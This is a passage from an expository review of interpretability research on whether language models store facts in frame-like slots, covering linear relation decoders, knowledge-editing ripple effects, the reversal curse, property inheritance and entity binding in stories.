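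The subject's last token doesn't hold everything, either. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained models to reproduce a full name from that token's vector. The best models succeeded for up to 65% of names. Phi-2 reached 93% when it could also copy from the original text. Reading only the last token may therefore miss a value that the model can still retrieve from elsewhere.

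### One map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a simple map can stand in for the model's computation from subject to answer. Let s be the subject's vector at a middle layer, and o the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. Their decoder has the form

o ≈ βWs + b

Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b, which stay the same for every subject, as a slot requires. The number β is a correction set once for each model.

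They estimated W and b from the model itself instead of training them. Call the model's own computation from s to o, in a sentence that expresses the relation, F. For each of eight example subjects, they calculated how a small change to the subject's vector would change the final vector, and then averaged:

J(i) = ∂F/∂s at s(i), W = average of J(i), b = average of [F(s(i)) − J(i) · s(i)]

The Jacobian lens averages the same kind of derivative, but over ordinary text rather than examples of one relation.

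A made-up case with very short vectors shows how the decoder works. Suppose that the first two numbers in s track brass and string instruments and the third tracks birthplace, and that o holds only a score for "trumpet" and a score for "guitar". Set β to 1, and let

trumpet = 2s₁ − s₂, guitar = −s₁ + 2s₂ + 1

| Subject | s | Trumpet | Guitar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Davis | (1, 0, 3) | 2 | 0 |
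| Cat Stevens | (0, 1, −2) | −1 | 3 |
| Miles Davis, edited | (0, 1, 3) | −1 | 3 |

The same two equations give the right instrument for both musicians, and working backwards from the scores gives the edit in the last row. Turning Miles Davis's scores into Cat Stevens's requires lowering the trumpet score by 3 and raising the guitar score by 3. The smallest change to s that does this is (−1, 1, 0), which leaves the birthplace unchanged.

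Hernandez and colleagues did the same with real vectors. After the edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". Averaged over relations, such edits produced the intended answer 81% of the time, so the model seems to use the directions that the decoder finds. The next section discusses whether these edits leave the other attributes as they should be.

The correction β is necessary because a derivative describes only small changes. When one real subject replaces another, the model's output changes about 2.5 times as much as W predicts for an athlete's sport, and about 4.2 times as much for a country's capital. A β of 2.25 worked best overall for GPT-J.

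A decoder can also recover an answer that the model doesn't give. Hernandez and colleagues wrote nearly 12,000 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. GPT-J then gave the true answer only 2% of the time, but the decoder ranked it first in 54% of cases when applied to the last mention of the subject. One would expect the value in a filled slot to stay readable like this even when the model outputs something else.

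### Where the map fails

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, including facts, common-sense knowledge, grammar and social stereotypes. For 48% of these relations, the decoder gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. They call this agreement faithfulness, whether or not the model's answer is right. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method agreed with GPT-J more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named 69 of them.

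In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found the same spread when they fitted the decoders to OLMo-3-7B, a more recent model with fully public training data. The decoder for a country's capital matched the model's output 87.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the decoder for a person's father. The figure for capitals is rough because the benchmark lists only 24 countries, but the gap is far too wide to be noise.

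Both kinds of score can be misleading, because researchers usually compare only the first token of an answer. Asked which university someone attended, OLMo-3-7B begins with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a decoder that always returned that word would score fairly well. The decoders for presidents' birth and election years at first scored 100%, but Rohweder and colleagues found that the model and decoder were both predicting a space before the digits. The corrected scores were 74% and 79%.

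A low score doesn't show that the attribute is absent, or even that no linear map can recover it. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to match a model's probabilities for the answers to a question about a text, using only the model's vector for that text. For the tense of a sentence, the probe's agreement score with the model was above 0.9 out of 1 for both Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, while decoders in the style of Hernandez and colleagues failed. The comparison isn't quite equal, since the probe was trained on thousands of sentences and had only three tenses to distinguish. Still, the result suggests that some failures come from estimating W with a handful of derivatives. The father relation is much harder because it has hundreds of possible names.

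### Decoders for properties

If each relation had its own slot, each should need its own decoder. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, found that the decoders overlap a great deal. They started with the same 47 relations. In GPT-J, one matrix W has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so 47 of them contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced the whole collection with a compact structure called a tensor network, in which every decoder is a mixture of shared parts:

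W(r) = P · [c₁(r) · T₁ + … + c_k(r) · T_k] · Q

Here Q compresses the subject's vector to a few numbers, the matrices T transform them, and P expands the result to full size. All relations share P, Q and the Ts and differ only in their mixing coefficients c(r), which a linear map computes from the model's vector for the relation.

With fewer than a million numbers, this structure beat the original decoders, which averaged 0.41. It had an advantage because Christ and colleagues trained it on the correct answers, whereas the original method uses eight examples. But it also beat separate compressed matrices, one for each relation, that they trained in the same way, so the sharing itself helped. The shared decoders did less well on subjects left out of training, where they matched or beat always guessing the most common answer for 34 of the 47 relations.

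To find out what the decoders share, Christ and colleagues applied each one to the subjects of every other relation. This gives a table of scores

F(j, l) = score of the decoder for relation j on the subjects and answers of relation l

If every relation had its own decoder, only the scores on the diagonal, where j = l, would be high. The table for the original 47 relations came close to that, but several scores off the diagonal exceeded 0.7. Christ and colleagues then assembled 79 relations, many chosen to overlap in meaning, and found blocks of interchangeable decoders. The decoders for the stereotyped gender of an occupation, a university degree and a character trait all scored around 0.65 on one another's subjects. The occupation decoder did better on character traits than the decoder fitted to them. Other blocks formed around countries and antonyms. The same pattern appeared in Llama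 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract broad properties rather than particular relations. For example, a "country" decoder returns the country associated with a city, a landmark or a dish. This is the best evidence so far for slots shared by many kinds of things, because the subjects can have little in common except the property.

Some blocks are unrelated to meaning. One contains relations in which the answer repeats the subject, as with a book and the film adapted from it. The decoder for a word's first letter works on superlatives, probably because "fast" and "fastest" begin with the same token. Some expected blocks did not form. The relations that Christ and colleagues grouped under age had nothing in common, and gender split into one block for roles and another for names.

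A frame must also distinguish between two slots that take the same kind of value. A watermelon is green outside and red inside, so a frame for fruit needs two colour slots. Christ and colleagues found that the decoders for a fruit's inside and outside colours both scored only about 0.3, and each did about as well on the other's relation as on its own. The decoders seem to recover a colour associated with the fruit, but not which part has that colour.

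Country decoders do better on a similar test. Rohweder and colleagues chose 22 countries, such as Australia, whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B knows both cities. They split each decoder into a subject-dependent part, βWs, and a constant part, b. The decoder for capitals got 12 of the 22 right. It still got 12 when they replaced its subject-dependent part with the one from the decoder for largest cities. The constant part alone got none. Perhaps the subject-dependent part raises the scores of both Canberra and Sydney, and the constant part favours the names of capitals. If so, the model distinguishes the two slots, but W mostly carries what they have in common.

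Christ and colleagues also tested whether the shared parts could produce a decoder for a relation left out of training. This worked only when the new relation was so similar to an old one that the old decoder would have worked too. With arithmetic relations such as "number plus 6", the new decoders were right 96% of the time, but these relations form a regular series that a mixture of shared parts can easily continue. For ordinary knowledge, there is no evidence yet of a general way to construct slots.

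### What a subject brings with it

Why should a capital be so much easier to read than a father? Rohweder and colleagues looked for the answer in the subject's vector. They built an entity lens, which estimates what a model is ready to produce about a thing before any particular question comes up. For a country, they put other countries into the sentence "X is known for", calculated the derivatives J(i) as before, and applied them to the difference between the country's vector and each of the others:

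lens(s) = average of J(i) · (s − s(i))

The lens has information about the subject's type, but not about the relation or any answers to it. Rohweder and colleagues converted its output into a ranked list of words and recorded the rank of the model's eventual answer.

| Relation | Decoder agrees with model | Typical rank of the answer in the lens |
|---|---|---|
| City to country | 89% | 3 |
| Country to capital | 87.5% | 7 |
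| Athlete to sport | 95% | 17 |
| Landmark to continent | 92% | 270 |
| Country to currency | 40% | 31,000 |
| Person to father | 7.5% | 5,100 |
| Company to chief executive | 5% | 32,000 |

Across 28 relations, the lens's ranking correlated with the decoder's success at about 0.74. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when Rohweder and colleagues left out each type of subject in turn. They infer that linear readability depends largely on what the subject's representation already carries rather than on the relation. Capitals are easy to read because the vector for France already evokes Paris, while a person's vector rarely evokes the father's name.

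The number of possible answers could explain the exceptions in the table. There are few continents, so a decoder can often pick the right one even if the landmark doesn't strongly evoke it. Fathers' names are nearly all different, so the decoder must choose among hundreds.

Six other models gave lower correlations, from 0.43 to 0.69, and in three of them the much simpler logit lens did as well as the entity lens or better. For Qwen3 8B, the logit lens reached 0.79. The entity lens reached 0.66, up from 0.34 before Rohweder and colleagues added a blank line in front of the prompt. The decoder's success also correlates with how often an answer occurs in the training documents (0.57 in OLMo-3-7B). The link between prominence and readability is probably real, but the entity lens is not yet a precise measure of prominence, and word statistics may explain part of the effect.

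This result is mixed evidence for frames. It supports the idea that a subject's vector carries many attributes before anyone asks for them. But everyone has a father, so a frame for people should have a slot for the father even when his identity is obscure. Rohweder and colleagues seem to have measured something closer to the strength of an association. The model often names the father correctly when asked, which counts against the possible reply that the slot exists but is only weakly filled. The model's answer must come by some route that the linear decoder misses.

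### A network that learned slots

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that training can produce something very close to slots, at least in a small network. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, began with a mathematical question about how a transformer can store facts cheaply. One possibility is a lookup table in the weights, with an entry for each pair of subject and relation. Another is to build the facts into the subject's own vector:

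s = [a₁, a₂, …, a_R]

Each block a(r) encodes the subject's answer for relation r. To answer a question about relation r, the rest of the network only needs to select block r. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store R facts about each of N subjects in this way, with vectors of length 6R·log(N) + 1. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only a fixed amount to the length.

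They then trained small networks on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, with answers assigned at random, to see whether ordinary training would find this solution, and it did. A linear map for each relation recovered nearly all the answers from the subjects' vectors, although the blocks were now overlapping sets of directions. When the researchers changed one answer in a subject's vector, the network's output for that relation changed to match, and its other answers mostly stayed the same.

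In their most convincing experiment, they froze the trained network, replaced all the facts with new random answers, and wrote these into the subjects' vectors using the maps they had already found. The network answered many of the new questions correctly with no further training. Its selector had therefore learned to read a given slot regardless of its contents, which a collection of separate associations could not do.

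Networks too small to store all their facts also made errors that fit this account. In 78–84% of these errors, the network answered with a fact about the right subject but from the wrong relation. Chance would produce such errors less than 1% of the time.

These slots lack much of what makes a frame. The answers were random, so a subject's value for one relation carried no information about its value for another, and the network had no constraints or defaults to learn. Ravfogel and colleagues also probed five pretrained language models and found that linear maps could recover attributes of people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, most clearly 50–80% of the way through the network. But they fitted a separate probe for each relation within each category and made no interventions. No one has yet run the experiment that would show a reusable selector in a large language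 model.

### Slots for some attributes

The evidence that models store some attributes in slots is stronger than the evidence for a general system of slots. Decoders for broad properties such as country and gender work across different kinds of subject. But many other facts that a model can recall have no good linear decoder, and some attention heads link particular names directly to answers. A model could easily use both slots and direct links, much as people remember some facts about cars through a general idea of cars and others individually.

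Frames also need links between categories, so that a beagle can inherit what is true of dogs. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) tested whether models represent such links. They put pairs of words into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together" and trained probes to identify the relation between them. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at the best layer was 98% for opposites, 84% for a word and a more specific one ("dog" and "beagle"), 75% for a word and a more general one ("dog" and "animal"), and 74% for synonyms. None of the test words appeared in the probes' training data, so simple memorisation by the probes is unlikely.

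Even so, this is only indirect evidence for frames. Both words were in the sentence, so the probe may detect a relation that the model computes while processing the sentence, rather than a "kind" slot in its representation of "beagle". Diera and Scherp showed that their interventions changed the probe's prediction, but they did not measure the effect on the model's own output. Testing whether a model passes properties from dogs to beagles would require changing some property of dogs and checking whether the model applies the change to beagles.

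### Before the question arrives

In most language models, attention cannot reach later tokens, so the vector at "Davis" in "Miles Davis plays the" cannot depend on "plays the". It would be the same in "Miles Davis was born in". The model therefore has to add information about Miles Davis to this vector independently of which attribute the rest of the sentence requires.

Hernandez and colleagues found that their decoders worked about as well when the model had read only the subject's name. Much of what the decoders read therefore depends on the name alone. Rohweder and colleagues show what can happen when the name is ambiguous. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens's top words include "machining" and "manufacturing", because "CNC" is also short for computerised control of machine tools. For Barry Sobel, an actor, they include "Jewish" and "Israel", apparently because of a well-known rabbi named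 Henry Sobel.

This makes it hard to compare the enriched vector with one of Barsalou's simulations, which depend on context. If someone asks whether a piano will fit into a pickup truck, the simulation should emphasize the truck's cargo bed rather than its radio. But in a model that reads "pickup truck" before the question, the vector at "truck" may already carry associations with both, and it cannot change when the piano is mentioned later. The vector looks more like the stored knowledge from which a person might build a simulation.

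The simulation, if there is one, could form at later tokens, where the model has access to both the truck and the question, or at the truck itself if the context comes first. In "The piano had to fit into the pickup truck," for example, the model could use the earlier words to adjust the truck's vector. Geva and colleagues compared subject-first and context-first prompts and found that information about the subject moved to the last token at about the same layers in both. They did not examine whether the earlier text changed which attributes the subject's vector carried.

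An experimenter looking for simulations should therefore vary the text before the subject and check whether the subject's attributes change together. If the model simulates the scene, then after "In the toy shop, Ana picked up a", the vector at "truck" should encode plastic wheels and a low price instead of a diesel engine and a weight in tonnes. Decoders fitted to ordinary trucks could show whether all of these values change. Most work on factual recall uses short sentences about famous names, where the context gives the model almost no reason to adjust the subject's attributes.

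## Whether changing one attribute changes the others

Researchers can test whether a model links a subject's attributes by changing one fact and checking which other answers change. Suppose someone edits a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the model stores a list of separate attributes, only the city should change. If it has a frame, attributes whose values are linked to the city should also change, and the rest should stay the same.

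| Question | Answer after the move |
|---|---|
| Which country is the tower in? | Italy instead of France |
| Which river runs near it? | The Tiber instead of the Seine |
| How tall is it? | About 330 metres, as before |
| In which year did it open? | 1889, as before |
| Which currency does the ticket office take? | Euros, as before |
| Which city is the Champ de Mars in? | Still Paris, but the tower no longer stands there |
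| Why did its builders put it up? | Unclear |

The last answer is unclear because the tower was built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris. That history still holds if the tower was later moved to Rome, but a tower that has always stood in Rome needs a different history. The currency makes a poor test question because a model that ignored the edit would give the same answer. Even careful evaluators can mix up what should change. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) uses the same edit in a guide for human raters. Its example of a passage that agrees with the old facts correctly keeps the Champ de Mars in Paris, but also places it near "the Eiffel Tower (Paris)".

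Frames also fill in missing details with defaults. A person who hears about a new iron tower in Rome will probably assume that visitors can go up it. Frames pass properties from general kinds to particular ones too, with exceptions. The Eiffel Tower inherits the tendency to rust from iron structures, while its half-size replica in Las Vegas inherits the tower's shape but not its height or location.

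The experiments on slots provide little evidence about links between attributes. Hernandez and colleagues scored their edits by whether the model named the new instrument, and did not score its other output about Miles Davis. Ravfogel and colleagues used random facts.

### How far an edit spreads

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, the first benchmark for a range of such consequences. It contains 4,000 edits, each with about 19 to 27 test questions. For the Eiffel Tower example, these would include logical consequences (it is now in Italy), two-step questions (who is the mayor of the city where it stands?), other names for it ("la tour Eiffel") and facts that should stay the same, such as its height. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only questions that the model could answer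 before the edit, so the failures can't come from facts the model never knew.

On the four older models tested, methods that edit the weights averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. Edits carried over to other names for the subject with at least 87% accuracy. But on GPT-2, the three methods averaged only 27–39% on logical consequences and 34–39% on facts that should have stayed the same. After one method's edits to GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 54% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more connected facts.

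That method, ROME (the name is an acronym), is a good illustration of how an edit can reach the wrong facts. It treats the weights W of one block as a memory that turns a key k, computed at the subject's name, into a value that helps to determine the answer. In simplified form, replacing the old value with a new one, v*, changes the weights to

W′ = W + (v* − W·k) · kᵀ / (k·k)

The tower's key now produces v*, and the model answers "Rome". For any other key q, the block's output shifts by

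(v* − W·k) · (q·k) / (k·k)

The edit therefore spreads to facts whose keys overlap with the tower's, whether or not they are logically related. "La tour Eiffel" probably has a similar key, which would explain the good results for other names. A question about the landmarks of Rome may have a very different key, so the edit may not reach it. The same change also feeds into answers about the tower's height, where it is unwanted, because the key often forms before the model has read which attribute the question concerns.

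More recent results are consistent with this. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on RippleEdits with GPT-J. On average, the edited model gave the new answer to 63% of the questions whose answers should have changed, but it also lost the right answer to 65% of those whose answers should have stayed the same. The model was more likely to lose facts whose keys were close to the edited one. Closeness helped the wanted changes only up to a point, since strongly overlapping facts may need different new answers. These are correlations, but *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) similarly found that an edit is more likely to spread between two facts if learning either one would change the weights in similar directions.

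Huang and colleagues also developed a method that did better. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 58–73% on the wanted changes and 64–72% on preserving other facts. However, every method in that comparison received related facts to edit along with the main one. If those edits include the fact that the tower is in Italy, a correct answer about the country doesn't show that the change spread from the main fact.

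Average scores also depend on which questions and edits they include. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that accuracy falls as questions require more steps. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 edits in each of several conditions, using both ordinary language models and models that can fill in missing words in any order. Between 18 and 99 edits succeeded, depending on the condition, so the scores for the edits' consequences came from different sets of facts and are not comparable.

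### Failed edits and disconnected storage

A model that still places the tower in France after an edit may lack any link between city and country, or it may have a link that the edit bypassed. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and started the prompt with an instruction to imagine that the new fact was true. On LLaMA 7B, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could often infer the consequences of a fact in its prompt, even though editing the same kind of fact into its weights did not produce them. But GPT-3 got only 31–69% of the logical consequences right with this method, partly because it often declined to answer.

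Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, more directly compared three ways of implanting a false fact in Llama 3.3 70B. They used a targeted edit to the weights, a persuasive prompt, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents from a world in which the fact was true. They tested 24 facts one at a time, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Then they gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model generally didn't use the new fact after the weight edit, but it generally did after prompting or document training, unless the fact was among the most absurd.

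The underlying model was the same, so the failure of the surgical edits is poor evidence that its knowledge is disconnected. The success of the documents doesn't prove that it is connected, either, because the model could have learned several of a fact's implications separately. Slocum and colleagues included some of these implications in their detailed descriptions of each fictional world, which they wrote partly to settle ambiguities like the tower's history. Training on a false law of gravity also affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, which is stronger evidence of connection. But a model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems and then correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text. One would expect a frame to supply the same value in both cases.

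Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited Gemma 2 2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, then looked for changes in its activations. Their editing method spreads a ROME-style change over several layers. They examined the activations with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates a block's computation with separate features. When the edited model completed a sentence about the tower's city, some features disappeared and others appeared, including features for the two cities' history, geography and associations as well as their names.

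The new features may concern Rome rather than the tower, so they are not clear evidence of coordinated change. A model about to produce "Rome" might activate features for Rome's history regardless of what it has stored about the Eiffel Tower. Friedman and Song also kept the transcoder fitted to the original model, which made it less reliable after the edit. They did show that the new features affect the answer. Across 24 edits, turning on a selection of them in the unedited model usually raised the new answer's score more than turning on the same number of features chosen for their overall influence. This is evidence about how the model produces the city's name, but it doesn't show how the model would answer questions about the river or the height.

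### The reversal curse

Links between facts can also fail without any editing. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, with each fact worded in 30 ways. The model named the person 97% of the time when given the description, but produced the description 0.1% of the time when given the name. Models that had learned the facts with the name first had similar trouble naming the person from the description, and gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help.

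The problem was milder for real facts. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent's name, could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. The model could reverse a fact easily if the fact was in the prompt.

We would not expect this from a frame with two-way links. In the room network, the weight from "oven" to "sink" is the same as the weight from "sink" to "oven", so each activates the other. Löbner's rule that an attribute has exactly one value could account for some of GPT-4's errors, because a mother may have several children. It can't account for the error about the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, because that description fits only one person. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that failing to swap two terms is not always an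 error. For example, if the Eiffel Tower were a tower in Rome, a tower in Rome would not necessarily be the Eiffel Tower.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the reversal curse partly to the training objective. Learning to predict the next word trains a model to go from the first name to the second, but not back. *DiffER* (2026) describes a related explanation based on the memory that ROME edits, in which a key retrieves a value but not the reverse.

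Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that small transformers can learn to reverse facts when each person or thing is a single symbol with its own vector. They trained the networks on invented facts, many in both directions and some in only one. When tested on the missing directions, the networks usually ranked the right answer at or near the top. But when Wang and Sun gave the people two-part names that shared first or last parts, accuracy fell to zero.

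Wang and Sun suggest that a transformer represents a person in one way when it reads the name and in another when it predicts the name, without joining the two. They call this a binding problem, though it differs from the problem of tracking which value belongs to which thing. Similar names also interfere with each other during learning. A redesigned network that predicted concepts instead of words did much better, but only because its designers knew in advance where the concepts would be. If Wang and Sun are right, a model can learn that a relation has an inverse and still lack a single representation of Uriah Hawthorne that connects both facts.

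Several remedies work without such a redesign. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". This raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed questions about real facts from almost zero to 50%.

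Their explanation is that training prefers simple weights. A stripped-down case with one couple shows the idea. Suppose the model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob, and each number is the strength of a link:

| | From Alice | From Bob |
|---|---|---|
| To Alice | 1 | x |
| To Bob | 1 | 1 |

The identity sentences put the 1s on the diagonal. Ma and colleagues show that, in a one-layer transformer, training favours weights with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when rows and columns repeat each other. For a two-by-two table, it is

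√(sum of the squared entries + 2 · |determinant|)

With no link back from Bob (x = 0), the norm is √5, or about 2.24. With a full link (x = 1), it is 2, so the simplest solution includes the fact omitted from training. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal entries can be zero. The norm is then 1 + x for x ≥ 0, so the simplest solution has no link back. The full proof also assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which supplies part of what the proof requires.

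A model that passes reversal tests may still store each fact twice, once in each direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. On three sets of invented facts, these models answered 60–100% of the reversed questions correctly. Ordinary language models trained with an adapted version of this method scored 17–99.5%. Accuracy fell to zero when training never required the model to predict the first name in a fact. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and linear probes found no distinctive step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned two separate entries for each fact.

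Their evidence is suggestive but not decisive. They compared the activations a model uses to predict one name with those it uses to predict the other, and these would probably differ even if both answers came from a single frame. The probes could also have missed a non-linear connection. But the experiment shows that the models needed direct practice in predicting the first name, which is hard to reconcile with a frame whose links automatically work in both directions.

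### Inheriting properties from a kind

A model could extend the properties of dogs to beagles by using either the fact that a beagle is a dog or the similarity between beagles and dogs. The two methods usually give the same answer, so a test needs cases in which their answers differ.

In 2023, Kanishka Misra, Julia Rayz and Allyson Ettinger published COMPS, a collection of sentence pairs that includes tests with invented words. A model should assign a higher probability to "a wug has a flat tail" after reading that a wug is a beaver than after reading that a wug is a gorilla. Many models behaved as if the invented animal inherited the real animal's property. But when the text also introduced a second invented animal of a different kind, performance dropped, in some cases below chance. Those models may have known that beavers have flat tails but lost track of which invented animal was the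 beaver.

In 2024, Juan Diego Rodriguez, Aaron Mueller and Kanishka Misra tested whether models extend properties by category membership or by similarity, using both the models' answers and interventions on their activations. They found that a model is most likely to extend a new property from one category to another if the second both belongs to the first and resembles it. Under a strict inheritance rule, resemblance wouldn't matter, so a new property of all birds would apply equally to robins and penguins. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in the 1990s that people don't follow this rule either, and extend properties more readily to typical members of a category. The 2024 result is therefore evidence against a strict hierarchy of categories, but it is compatible with Barsalou's looser, associative frames.

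There is also some evidence of hierarchy in the geometry of models. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Kiho Park and colleagues examined more than 900 related concepts in Gemma and Llama 3. After rescaling the space, they found that the vector for a general kind is roughly perpendicular to whatever distinguishes a more specific kind from it:

animal · (dog − animal) ≈ 0

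If this is right, changing "dog" to "cat" would leave the "animal" part intact, as it should if subtypes share inherited properties. But the equation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it holds for any direction on which all animal words, including dog words, score the same. A space with thousands of dimensions often has such a direction even if the words in the group have nothing in common.

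The recursion in Barsalou's frames covers parts, such as a tower's lift, as well as kinds. The geometry of "dog" and "animal" doesn't show how a model could represent a lift as part of one tower and keep that lift's speed separate from the speed of another tower's lift.

### Filling in what a text leaves unsaid

Someone who reads that a man left the bank at sixty will probably infer that he worked there and retired. If they read that he left the bank after talking with a friend, they will probably think he just left the building. *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) is a test of such differences based on FrameNet, a database of frames in Fillmore's sense. Each question describes a situation, such as a man quitting his job, and asks which of two sentences with the same verb fits it.

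Several large models beat the human score of 96.3% on the 599 English items. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 99.3%, GPT-5 99.1%, and two open models with around 30 billion parameters both reached 98.6%. GPT-5 also wrote the items, which could have helped it, but that wouldn't explain Gemini's score. The human score may be too high, because Yano and Sasano kept only items that at least two of the three annotators had answered correctly. Smaller models did much worse. Qwen3.5-2B scored 48.5% when it answered directly and 80.3% when it reasoned first.

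The large models are clearly good at telling these situations apart. But the question mentions quitting a job, so the model only has to recognise that detail, not supply it. When Yano and Sasano asked models to identify the FrameNet frame directly, GPT-5 scored 84% and Gemini 82.5%. Some of the difference may come from FrameNet's particular categories, since a model could understand the sentence and still choose a different frame.

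An earlier study, *FrameEOL* (Yano, Yamada and colleagues, 2025), looked for frames in the models' own vectors. It asked models to name the frame for a verb in a sentence, took the final vector before the answer, and grouped verbs by the similarity of these vectors. With the simpler of two grouping methods, Gemma 3 12B scored 16 out of 100 for agreement with FrameNet. The score rose to 58.6 when the prompt contained five examples and to 71.9 after training on FrameNet. Examples in a prompt don't change the weights, so much of the relevant knowledge must already have been in the model, but without them its vectors matched FrameNet's frames poorly.

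Recognising the roles within a frame is harder. In *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?*, Devasier, Mediratta and Li (2025) gave models a sentence, a frame and definitions of its roles, and asked which words filled each role. In a sentence about giving to charity, the roles include the donor and the recipient. After training on the task, Phi-4 scored 0.79 out of 1 overall and 0.71 on frames missing from its training data, but only 0.52 on unfamiliar roles. A model with a general ability to set up and fill new slots should see its score drop less on unfamiliar roles, though some of those roles may be rare or difficult.

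None of these scores shows how a model stores information. A model could do as well on FrameBench with separate associations, such as one between "at the age of sixty" and retirement, as with a frame for employment. The reversal experiments suggest that a model can get a perfect score even if it stores the same fact as two unconnected entries.

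## Whether a model keeps an updated picture of a described scene

Suppose a story puts a watch in Box 1 and a coin in Box 2, moves the watch to Box 3, puts a key in Box 1 and then asks what Box 1 contains. A model could keep a picture of all the boxes and update it after every sentence, so that the answer is ready before the question comes. Or it could wait for the question, look back for the sentences that mention Box 1 and work out the box's contents from them. Someone listening to the story has to rely mostly on keeping a picture, whereas a transformer can look back at the text.

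Keeping an updated picture of the scene is closer to what Barsalou means by simulation. His simulations are partial, though, so a person might well lose track of a box that seemed unimportant. Whether or not it keeps such a picture, the model needs binding to keep the coin with Box 2 and the key with Box 1.

### How a model finds what is in a box

The simplest tests involve no changes. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B, an open model from 2023, lists of seven objects in seven lettered boxes and then asked about one box. A shortened version of such a prompt is "The pen is in Box F, the cup is in Box Q, the hat is in Box X. Box Q contains the". The model gave the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. A set of 72 attention heads did equally well when the researchers replaced the output of every other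 head with its average. These heads form four groups, which pass information along in order:

1. At the first "Q", one group collects information from the phrase about the cup.
2. At the second "Q", another group attends to the first "Q" and picks up the cup's place in the list, which is second.
3. At the final "the", a third group copies this place from the second "Q".
4. Also at the final "the", a fourth group uses the place to attend to "cup" and copies the word.

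The researchers tested what the two middle groups of heads carry by patching them from a prompt about its third box into a prompt about its first. This moved the model's answer towards the third object in the receiving prompt's list, which was not the correct answer to either prompt. The heads were therefore mainly passing on a position, rather than a letter or an object's name.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a more elaborate version in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model reads a story in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and it must say what Carla believes the cup contains. It gives each person, container and drink an order tag, such as "second person". It keeps one copy of the tag, the address, beside information it may need later, and another copy, the pointer, where it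 needs that information. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the information forward, a process the researchers call a lookback.

The model answers the question about Carla using two lookbacks. In layers 33–38, the vector at "coffee" holds the tags for the second person, the second container and coffee itself, which is tagged "second drink". Once the model has processed the question, the vector at the final token holds pointers to the second person and container, which the model uses to retrieve the "second drink" tag. Between layers 52 and 56, it replaces that tag with "coffee". The best evidence comes from patching in the final token's vector from another story, where the right answer was the first drink, tea. Patching at layers 34–52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in the original story, although "beer" was not the right answer to either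 question. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea".

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn to store addresses because they process a text before receiving any questions about it. But their stories had only two people and two objects, so order tags had little chance to fail.

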